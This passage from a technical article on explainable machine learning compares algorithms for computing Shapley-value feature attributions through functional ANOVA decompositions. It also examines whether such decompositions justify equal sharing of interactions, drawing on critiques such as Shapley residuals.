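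The computation stays small even if the decomposition we know belongs to a different value function. Hu and Wang compute the Shapley values of each component separately under the baseline or marginal rule and add them up. A component with k features defines a game with 2^k coalitions, so a main effect requires 2 coalition values and a pair requires 4. The model with 20 features therefore requires 20·2 + 190·4 = 800 coalition values instead of more than a million.

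Hiabu and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with a sum of two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and one that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. If we treat the sum as a single function of five features, its marginal decomposition requires an average over each of the 2^5 − 1 = 31 non-empty sets of features. If we decompose each tree separately, we need 3 averages for the first and 7 for the second, 10 in total. These averages are also easier to estimate, because they involve the joint distribution of at most three features instead of five.

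### When we know only the order of the model

Often we have no decomposition but can put an upper bound on the order of the interactions. For example, a sum of depth-4 trees has no interactions among more than four features. Hu and Wang prove that this bound alone is enough to calculate exact baseline or marginal Shapley values from a small share of the coalitions.

If the model is additive, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so we need only one. If the order is 2, we need two marginal contributions. Let U be any coalition without feature i, and let W contain all the features that are neither in U nor i itself. Then

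φ_i = ½·[v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U)] + ½·[v(W ∪ {i}) − v(W)]

The interaction between i and another feature j affects i's marginal contribution only if j is already in the coalition. Since j is in exactly one of U and W, the average includes half of the interaction, as the equal split requires.

For orders 3 and 4, let D_m be feature i's average marginal contribution to coalitions with m members. Solving Hu and Wang's equations for the weights gives

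φ_i = (7 − d)/12 · (D_0 + D_(d−1)) + (d − 1)/12 · (D_1 + D_(d−2))

With 20 features, this takes 40 marginal contributions per feature instead of 524,288. Orders 5 and 6 take 382.

The formula is wrong if the model has interactions among more than four features. It gives each feature in a k-feature component (k ≥ 3) a share of (7 − k)/12. This is correct for three and four features, but in a five-way interaction each feature gets 1/6 instead of 1/5, and in a seven-way interaction each gets 0. If the order is unknown, Hu and Wang therefore increase the assumed order step by step until the attributions stop changing.

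They timed these methods on 10,000 inputs to polynomial models with known formulas. With 20 features, the times in seconds were:

| Method | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component by component | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Formula for a known order | 0.08 | 0.84 | 5.85 |
| 100 random orders of entry | 4.61 | 4.60 | 5.04 |

The random orders give an approximation, while the other two methods are exact. When Hu and Wang did not assume the model's order, which was 6, the step-by-step search took 26.8 seconds.

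### Why KernelSHAP works with few samples

KernelSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values by regression. It calculates the values of some coalitions and fits an additive approximation to them, in which each feature adds a fixed amount, its attribution, whenever it is present. The approximation must match the values of the empty and full coalitions exactly, and KernelSHAP weights the other coalitions so that a regression on all of them would give the exact Shapley values.

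We can see from the components why a small sample can be enough. Suppose the model has no interactions above order 2, and for each sampled coalition S we also include its complement, all the other features. A pair's interaction adds its full value to the value of S minus the value of its complement if both features are in S, subtracts it if both are outside, and contributes nothing if S contains just one of them. Giving each feature half of the interaction produces the same difference in all three cases, so the Shapley values fit every such difference perfectly.

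Each feature is in exactly one of the two coalitions, so the sum of the two fitted values is the same for every choice of attributions. The Shapley values therefore minimise the squared error for any sample of coalitions, however small, that determines a unique solution.

For six features, 12 well-chosen coalitions are enough to allocate main effects and pairwise interactions correctly. One such set is the six single features and the six coalitions that leave out one feature. With this set, the regression starts from the average of each feature's main effect and its full effect (the sum of all components that contain it). If these averages do not sum to the required total, the regression adds the same correction to every feature. A pairwise interaction is part of the full effect but not of the main effect, so the average includes half of it and no correction is necessary.

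A three-way interaction breaks this pattern. The average for each of its three features again includes half the interaction's value. These halves add up to one and a half times that value, and the regression subtracts the excess equally from all six features. If the interaction has a value of 6, its three features get 2.5 each instead of 2, and the other three get −0.5 each instead of 0. With too few coalitions, higher-order interactions can therefore produce nonzero attributions for features that have no effect.

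Pairing each random order of entry with its reverse also improves estimates. In the two-feature model with the baseline at zero, feature 1 gets a credit of 1 or −0.4 at (1, −0.7), depending on which feature enters first. The average over m random orders has a standard error of 0.7/√m, or 0.07 for 100 orders. Pairing removes this error because each pair gives the two credits in the formula for order 2. Hu and Wang derive the standard error for a similar model and find that it is proportional to the size of the interaction.

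None of these shortcuts is safe for the conditional rule, since dependent features can produce interactions even when the model is additive.

### Exact components of tree ensembles

Hiabu and colleagues implemented their decomposition in an R package, glex. For XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, the algorithm goes through each tree once. For every subset of the tree's features, it records the tree's prediction with that subset averaged out. It then combines these predictions with alternating signs and adds up the results over all trees. For pairwise interactions, glex took about as long as XGBoost's TreeSHAP implementation.

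The number of records per input depends on how many features each tree uses. Hiabu and colleagues give this number as 2^D for a tree of depth D, but such a tree can split on more than D features. In their example, the tree that splits on features 3, 4 and 5 has depth 2 and requires 2^3 = 8 records.

The paper's theory concerns the marginal rule, but its XGBoost algorithm averages features out by the path-dependent rule of the original TreeSHAP. Under that rule, two trees with identical outputs can have different components. The paper's algorithm for random planted forests, a tree-based model that consists of low-order terms, instead uses the joint frequencies of the features being averaged out, so it estimates the marginal decomposition.

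Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm (2025) also decomposes a trained tree ensemble, but it estimates the generalized functional ANOVA from a data sample. According to Ferrere and colleagues, it is limited to shallow trees and assumes that no leaf is empty, so it is unsuitable for data in which many feature combinations never occur.

### Surrogate decompositions

PDD-SHAP, which Gevaert and Saeys proposed in 2022, works for any model because it only needs the model's outputs. It replaces the model with an approximate decomposition, built up from small subsets of features:

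1. Choose a background sample of the data and a highest order k.
2. For a subset of at most k features, give these features the values they have in one background row, and average the model's output over the other features' values in all the rows.
3. Subtract the components already fitted for smaller subsets.
4. Repeat this for every background row, and fit a small model, such as a regression tree, to the results.

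Splitting each fitted component equally among its features then gives attributions for any number of predictions without further calls to the original model. Gevaert and Saeys assume independent features, but the method does not need this assumption to approximate marginal SHAP values. It takes the values of the features being averaged over from whole rows, which preserves the dependence between those features.

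PDD-SHAP was tested on gradient-boosting models for five data sets, with 100 background rows and up to 1,000 predictions. At k = 2, the R² between its attributions and those from an existing sampling method was close to 0.9 or higher for most data sets. On a credit data set with 20 features, PDD-SHAP with k = 2 took 12.5 seconds for 1,000 predictions, compared with 1,125 seconds for KernelSHAP and 73 seconds for the fastest sampling method. But k = 4 requires 6,195 fitted components and took 370 seconds to train, so PDD-SHAP would take less total time than the fastest sampling method only after about 5,100 predictions.

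Gevaert and Saeys justify leaving out high-order components partly on the grounds that the equal split divides each component by its number of features. This reduces each feature's error but not the total error, because a component with five features is missing from five attributions. In the two-feature model with a correlation of 0.3, k = 1 gives attributions of 0.4 and −1.3 at (1, −0.7) instead of 0 and −1.7, because it omits the interaction, which is −0.8 at that point.

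Including more components does not always help, because high-order components are hard to estimate, as the checkerboard test showed. If the 128 coalition values behind a seven-way component have independent errors with standard deviation s, the component has an error of about 11·s. A Shapley value calculated from the same coalition values has an error of about 0.3·s. The errors in the components cancel if we split all the components among their features, but not if we drop those above some order.

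### Gaussian processes

*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) avoids truncation for one class of models. A Gaussian process predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to each of the n training points. In a functional-ANOVA Gaussian process, this similarity is a sum of terms, one for every subset of features. Each term is a product of single-feature similarities z_j, multiplied by a weight w_q that depends only on the number q of features in the subset. Each single-feature similarity averages to zero over its own feature, so the terms form a classical functional ANOVA.

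The model can contain all 2^d components, but we can calculate the Shapley values without listing them. One training point's contribution to the Shapley value of feature i is proportional to

z_i · Σ from q = 0 to d − 1 of w_(q+1)/(q + 1) · e_q

where e_q is the sum of all products of q different similarities among the other features. For three other features, with similarities a, b and c,

e_2 = ab + ac + bc = [(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)] / 2

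The right side uses only sums of powers, so it can be computed without listing the products. Newton's identities give a similar shortcut for every q. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the whole computation takes on the order of n·d² operations.

The new algorithm took 0.62 seconds on artificial data sets with 500 samples and 22 features, while direct enumeration took more than 2,600 seconds. Enumeration did not finish within five hours with 25 features, but the new algorithm took only a few seconds even with 100.

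A Gaussian process also describes how uncertain its predictions are, and this uncertainty carries over to the attributions. For one building in a data set on energy efficiency, two features had similar mean attributions, but one attribution was much more uncertain than the other.

The shortcut depends on the product structure of the model, so it does not help explain an already trained neural network or tree ensemble. The condition that each similarity averages to zero also uses a separate distribution for each feature. The attributions are therefore SHAP values for a population with independent features, even if the features in the data are correlated.

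### Estimators for the generalized functional ANOVA

For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues can find an exact solution to their system of equations for the components when there are up to about 10,000 combinations of categories. To check the results, they used two data sets in which all combinations are equally common. This makes the features independent, so the attributions should equal SHAP values. The exact calculation took 0.5 seconds for 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for 12,960.

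Some of Ferrere and colleagues' attributions differ substantially from those of KernelSHAP, although they conclude that the two match. The largest mean squared differences for a single feature and class were 0.029 and 0.044 in the two data sets, or typical differences of 0.17 and 0.21. If the outputs are probabilities, as in other examples in the paper, sampling alone is unlikely to explain this, because an average of probabilities over KernelSHAP's 200 background rows has a standard error of at most 0.035.

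In larger data sets, most combinations never occur, and the decomposition is no longer unique. The algorithm goes through the candidate functions in order, starting with main effects, and skips any function that the earlier ones can reproduce on the observed rows. As a result, the attributions can depend on the order of the columns. In one test, feature 3 always equals feature 2, and the model returns the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3. Because feature 2 comes first, the algorithm gives feature 3 an attribution of zero, even though the formula uses it. If the two columns were swapped, feature 2 would get zero instead.

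A few components reproduce some models much better than others. For a classifier of mushrooms with 22 features, main effects reproduced the predictions almost perfectly on the 8,124 observed rows. For a classifier of poker hands, they explained only 0.3% of the variance, which makes sense because a pair or a straight depends on several cards together. Ferrere and colleagues then used 5,000 functions, including interactions, and divided the unexplained part of each prediction equally among all the features. This makes the attributions add up to the correct total, but a feature that the model ignores can receive a share.

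For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues use a similar approach:

1. Rescale every feature to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate the densities of single features and, if the decomposition includes interactions, of pairs.
3. Divide products of polynomials by these densities to get functions that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality.
4. Select useful functions and fit their coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares.

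They include only main effects and pairwise interactions, with polynomials of degree 10 or lower. This gives 2,881 candidate functions for eight features, including the constant, and would give 324,811 for 81 features. For the data set with 81 features, they used only main effects.

Across six data sets and four model types, the estimated components explained 85% to 100% of the variance of the model's outputs. For a neural network trained on census data, decomposing the predictions for all 48,842 people took about 0.6 seconds. But the estimated densities are imperfect, so the components satisfy hierarchical orthogonality only approximately. The largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was almost 0.1.

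Ferrere and colleagues also plotted their main effects alongside SHAP values. In the census data, the main effect of age followed the central trend of the KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP values, and agreed closely with TreeHFD where there were many data points. In an artificial example with known components, all the methods gave an irrelevant feature values near zero. The features in that example had pairwise correlations of only about 0.17, so it is a weak test of how the methods differ when features are dependent.

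They describe the vertical scatter of SHAP values in such plots as noise and argue that an explanation need not account for the last few percent of the variance. But interactions also produce such scatter, so a smooth main-effect curve leaves out the interactions along with the noise.

### Which attributions each method computes

All of these methods require a choice of reference point or feature distribution before they can compute any component. The table shows the attributions that they would give for the two-feature model at (1, −0.7), with jointly normal features and a correlation of 0.3, if there were no estimation error:

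| Method | Quantity | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, PDD-SHAP with k = 2, glex for random planted forests | Marginal SHAP | 0 | −1.7 |
| Hu and Wang, marginal rule | Marginal SHAP | 0 | −1.7 |
| Hu and Wang, baseline at (0, 0) | Baseline SHAP | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | SHAP for independent features | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| TreeHFD, Ferrere and colleagues | Equal split of the generalized ANOVA | 0.140 | −1.840 |
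| glex for XGBoost | Path-dependent SHAP | depends on the trees | depends on the trees |

Sampling more orders of entry does not bring the baseline and marginal attributions closer together. With 10,000 random orders, the standard error of feature 1's baseline attribution falls to 0.007, but the attribution is still 0.3, while its marginal attribution is 0.

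## Whether the decomposition justifies Shapley values without game theory

Fast algorithms for Shapley values are useful only if there is a reason to want these values in the first place. The usual reason is Shapley's theorem that no other rule satisfies his axioms. Two papers of 2023 offer an alternative. Hiabu and colleagues present "a new interpretation of SHAP values which is not game-theoretically motivated", and Bordt and von Luxburg a motivation that "does not require value functions or the Shapley formula". If this works, someone who finds the axioms unconvincing for models could still accept the attributions. To check, we can list what each argument assumes:

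| Game-theoretic argument | Decomposition argument |
|---|---|
| A value function v(x, S) | An identification constraint on the components |
| Efficiency: the attributions sum to f(x) minus the reference value | The shares of each component sum to that component |
| Null player: a feature that never changes the value gets zero | Only the features in S share f_S |
| Additivity: the attributions for two games add up | A feature's attribution is the sum of its shares |
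| Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal attributions | The shares of a component are equal |

The entries in the top row are interchangeable because each value function corresponds to exactly one decomposition. The other entries on the right make up the equal-split formula, which has a counterpart for every axiom even though it looks like a single assumption.

Efficiency, the requirement that attributions sum to the prediction, appears in both columns, for example. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) see no clear reason why importance should be additive when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Under the decomposition, it is the sum of the feature's shares of the components that include it, with each component split equally among its features. But the decomposition doesn't explain why the attributions should sum to the prediction,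 because the components already do and the summaries of individual features don't have to.

### Adding up shares

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to additivity because it concerns the sum of two games, which they call "not especially meaningful". To show what the axiom excludes, they consider a rule that gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among all other features. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. But for the model 10·x1 + x2 with independent features of mean 0, it would give each feature 5.5 at (1, 1), while Shapley values would give them 10 and 1. They concede that additive models need additivity to prevent such results, but they consider Shapley values just as uninformative for non-additive models if we want to know which changes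 to the inputs would change the prediction most.

The decomposition argument excludes this rule too, because feature 2 has no claim on the main effect of feature 1. To do so, it assumes that we can divide each component on its own and add up the results. This is a form of additivity, but a weaker one than Shapley's axiom. It adds only components of the model we are explaining, so it needs no second model, and it allows the shares to depend on the model. Suppose that we divide each interaction in proportion to its features' main effects. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, feature 1 would then receive:

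- 1 + 1 = 2 for the model x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2
- 1 for the model x1 + x2
- 2 + 4/3, or about 3.33, for the sum of the two models, 2·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x1·x2

Every attribution here is a sum of shares, but the attributions are not additive across models, since 2 and 1 do not add up to 3.33. To recover Shapley's additivity, we also have to assume that the shares are the same for every model.

This stronger assumption, additivity, has some meaning for models. It lets us explain a boosted ensemble tree by tree, because the ensemble is a sum of trees. It also makes marginal attributions averages of baseline attributions, as Herren and colleagues show. Both properties are convenient, but neither determines how to divide an interaction among its features.

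### Dividing an interaction equally

In the two-feature model with the baseline at zero, the components at (1, −0.7) are 1, −0.7 and an interaction of −1.4. We can divide the interaction in any ratio without changing the total:

| Shares of the interaction (feature 1 : feature 2) | φ_1 | φ_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 (Shapley value) | 0.3 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.067 | −1.167 | −1.1 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.533 | −1.633 | −1.1 |
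| 0 : 1 | 1 | −2.1 | −1.1 |

If we use the 2:1 ratio for every model with two features, the resulting attributions violate only one of Shapley's axioms, symmetry. But symmetry does not apply directly to this prediction, because the features have different values alone, 1 and −0.7, and so are not interchangeable. We can apply it only after using additivity to separate the interaction from the main effects, as in Shapley's proof.

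Lundberg and Lee claimed in 2017 that their axioms made symmetry redundant. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1). Giving all the credit to the third feature satisfies Lundberg and Lee's other axioms, but the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

Both decomposition papers start with Shapley values and prove that these divide each component equally. To justify Shapley values with this result, we would need a reason for equal shares other than symmetry, and neither paper provides one.

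One possible reason to divide an ANOVA component equally among its features is that, when features are independent, the component averages to zero over any one of them, so all are equally necessary for it. Kumar and colleagues present it as a problem that when a model multiplies independent features with mean 0, each feature receives the same attribution, however much their values differ. At (10, 0.1), for example, x1·x2 equals 1 and each feature receives 0.5. Setting either feature to its mean reduces the output to 0, so equal credit is reasonable if we are asking about removal. But raising x1 by 0.01 adds only 0.001 to the output, while raising x2 by the same amount adds 0.1. The equal attributions do not show this difference.

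Equal treatment also depends on what we count as a feature. Kumar and colleagues show that under the conditional rule, adding a copy of one feature can change the attributions of all the features. Suppose features A and B have no main effects and an interaction of 6, so each receives 3. If we add a feature C that always equals B, A receives 4, and B and C receive 1 each. A's share rises from a half to two thirds, although the predictions and the information in the data are the same.

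### Alternatives to equal shares

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that, of Shapley's axioms, only efficiency is critical for explaining models. They recommend considering all the rules that split each dividend using non-negative weights that sum to 1, which makes equal weights one choice among many.

Making some orders of entry more likely than others also produces unequal shares. The 2:1 ratio results if feature 1 enters last with probability 2/3. Shapley's equal probabilities have the highest entropy, which makes them a natural default for someone with no reason to prefer any order. Causal knowledge can supply such a reason. In 2019, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which can be restricted to orders in which causes enter before their effects. Under that restriction, if x1 influences x2,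 feature 2 always enters last and receives the whole interaction, which is the 0:1 ratio in the table.

Proportional Shapley values need no causal knowledge. They divide each dividend in proportion to the absolute values its members have alone. In the two-feature model, these are 1 and 0.7, so feature 1 bears about 59% of the interaction and receives 0.176. But for the model 2·x1·x2, both features have a value of 0 alone, so the rule does not define any shares. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) use proportional values alongside ordinary Shapley values to explain the width of prediction intervals, a measure of a model's uncertainty. They take agreement between the two feature rankings as a sign that the ranking is not sensitive to the sharing rule.

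The sharing rule can even determine whether an ignored feature receives credit. Consider the variance of x1 + x2 when a third feature has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 and all three have variance 1. By the formula in *Beyond Shapley Values*, the Shapley effect of feature 3 is about 20% of the variance. Proportional marginal effects, a method that Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, give it zero and the other two features half each. This method starts from the variance lost by removing features, and removing feature 3 alone loses none. The main complaint about the conditional rule is that it credits ignored features. In Il Idrissi and colleagues' own example, a different allocation removes that credit, although they write that an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function.

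*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the model's behaviour between a baseline and a new input. It divides each feature's change into m steps, treats the steps as players, and adds up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For the model x1·x2² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), one step per feature gives equal shares, two steps give feature 1 a share of 5/12, and its share approaches 1/3 as the number of steps grows. In a test on German credit data, accounting for the model's behaviour between the inputs changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

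These shares depend on how the features are measured. If we record z = x2² instead of x2, the same model becomes x1·z, and each feature gets half. Equal shares do not change under such a transformation. Belahcen and Mussard also still use the symmetry axiom, since they apply it to the steps. Their introductory example is meant to show the weakness of equal shares, but its interaction is x1·x2, which their own method also splits equally.

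An identification constraint determines the components but not how to divide them, so it is compatible with all these rules. Equal shares are still a reasonable default, but the reasons are symmetry and a lack of information favouring one feature.

### Choosing a constraint instead of a value function

The decomposition argument might still improve how the value function is chosen. One could object that it adds nothing, because value functions and decompositions correspond one to one. Bordt and von Luxburg describe their motivation as equivalent to the original one.

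Two equivalent descriptions can still be useful for different purposes. Shapley's axioms tell us how to turn a game into attributions, but not which game to use. A constraint on components, by contrast, has consequences that we can compare by statistical criteria. The comparison below is for dependent features:

| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional | Generalized ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the terms of an additive model, up to constants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
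| Components uncorrelated with lower-order effects | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coalition values are predictions or average predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defined for any dependence between features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses f only where there are data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| φ_1 in the two-feature model at (1, −0.7) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.140 |

The table omits uniqueness because it does not help us choose a value function. Every value function in the table has exactly one set of dividends whenever it is well defined. A uniqueness theorem shows that a constraint is enough to determine the components, but another constraint can also be enough and determine different ones.

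Requiring a decomposition to recover additive models is more selective. This excludes the conditional rule and the decomposition that puts all of f into one component and gives every feature f(x)/d. It still allows the baseline rule, the marginal rule and the generalized ANOVA, which give feature 1 three different attributions. Of these, orthogonality selects the generalized ANOVA, but its coalition values are no longer average predictions, and it requires restrictions on how the features can depend on each other.

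The properties in the table cannot all hold at once, so we have to give up at least one. The criteria make this choice more precise but do not determine it, because it depends on the application, as does the choice of value function.

Faithfulness to the model's formula does not settle the choice of decomposition either, partly because a function can have more than one formula. Il Idrissi and colleagues use this criterion to argue for a decomposition based on hierarchical orthogonality. For the model x1 + x2 + x1·x2, with normal features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, they report attributions of x1 + x1·x2/2 and x2 + x1·x2/2. These attributions cannot come from their decomposition when ρ is not zero, because they sum to f(x) instead of f(x) − ρ, the difference from the average prediction. They are the baseline attributions with the reference point (0, 0). Hierarchical orthogonality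 moves part of the product into the main effects, as it did in our two-feature model.

None of these criteria supports equal shares. An additive model has no interactions under the marginal rule, so the 2:1 ratio recovers its terms as well as the Shapley value does. Orthogonality is a property of the components before we divide them. The decomposition argument can therefore support a particular set of components, but deriving Shapley values from them still requires additivity and symmetry in some form.

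### Whether to divide interactions at all

Some critics reject every way of dividing an interaction among single features. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the models x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3, with independent features of mean 0. At (1, 1, 1), both models return 3 and every feature has a Shapley value of 1. But raising x2 by 1 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's.

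They also construct a model that decides on admissions by gender and department,

f(g, d) = g + d − 2·g·d

where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. The model admits anyone with a positive output. A woman who applies to department 1 gets an output of 0, so the model rejects her, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features have mean 0 and are independent, her main effects are 1 and 1 and the interaction is −2. Both attributions are zero, and someone who reads only the attributions would miss the discrimination.

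The same can happen in a model trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. For one input, knowing the light level raised the predicted probability of occupancy by 0.16 when the hour was unknown, but lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. Averaging the two gives the light level an attribution of −0.04, which makes it look unimportant.

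They propose the Shapley residual to warn of such cases. We can picture the coalitions as the corners of a cube, with an edge wherever one feature joins a coalition. We write feature 1's marginal contributions on the edges where it joins and 0 on all the others. If feature 1 has no interactions, these numbers are some game's increases in value along the edges. Otherwise, we choose the game whose increases fit them best by least squares. Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst proved that this game's value for the full set of features is feature 1's Shapley value. The remaining errors on the edges are feature 1's Shapley residual.

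In the two-feature model at (1, −0.7), with the baseline at zero, the best-fitting game gives the full set a value of 0.3. The error on each of the four edges is 0.35 or −0.35, so the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of squared errors) is 0.7. With two features, this length is always half the size of the interaction. The length is 0.4 under the marginal rule and about 0.89 under the conditional rule.

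This derivation of the Shapley value uses least squares instead of axioms, but it gives every edge the same weight, so it treats all features alike from the start. The residual is also less informative than the components, because its length does not show the sign of an interaction. Calculating the residual exactly requires the value of every coalition, which limits the calculation to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues had not tested whether the residual helps people make better decisions about models.

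Hiabu and colleagues present a new interpretation of SHAP values, but they conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation has to specify all interactions to be meaningful. They therefore argue against reporting SHAP values alone. Bordt and von Luxburg likewise do not claim that Shapley values are an appropriate explanation for every function. Neither paper uses the decomposition as a general justification for Shapley values.

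Defenders can reply that people need a summary. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that a full decomposition is hard to interpret because it has 2^d terms, whereas Shapley values give one number per feature. According to Herren and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also answered the critics, arguing that nothing is wrong with the general approach. Hiabu and colleagues would answer that many models contain only low-order interactions, so a complete list of terms can be short.

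A complete list of component values doesn't solve every problem critics raise. Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a single-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard normal. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the average is 0, so the feature receives 2. Someone might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but x = 1 is already the maximum. The component's value at this point is also 2, and equally misleading, because there is no interaction to divide. A graph of the component function would show the maximum.

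The equal split matters more when interactions are larger. In the two-feature model with a zero baseline, feature 1's attribution at (1, −0.7) can be anywhere from −0.4 to 1 if the shares are non-negative, so even its sign depends on the sharing rule. If the interaction were −0.1 instead of −1.4, the range would be 0.9 to 1, and a user could report the Shapley value without defending equal shares.
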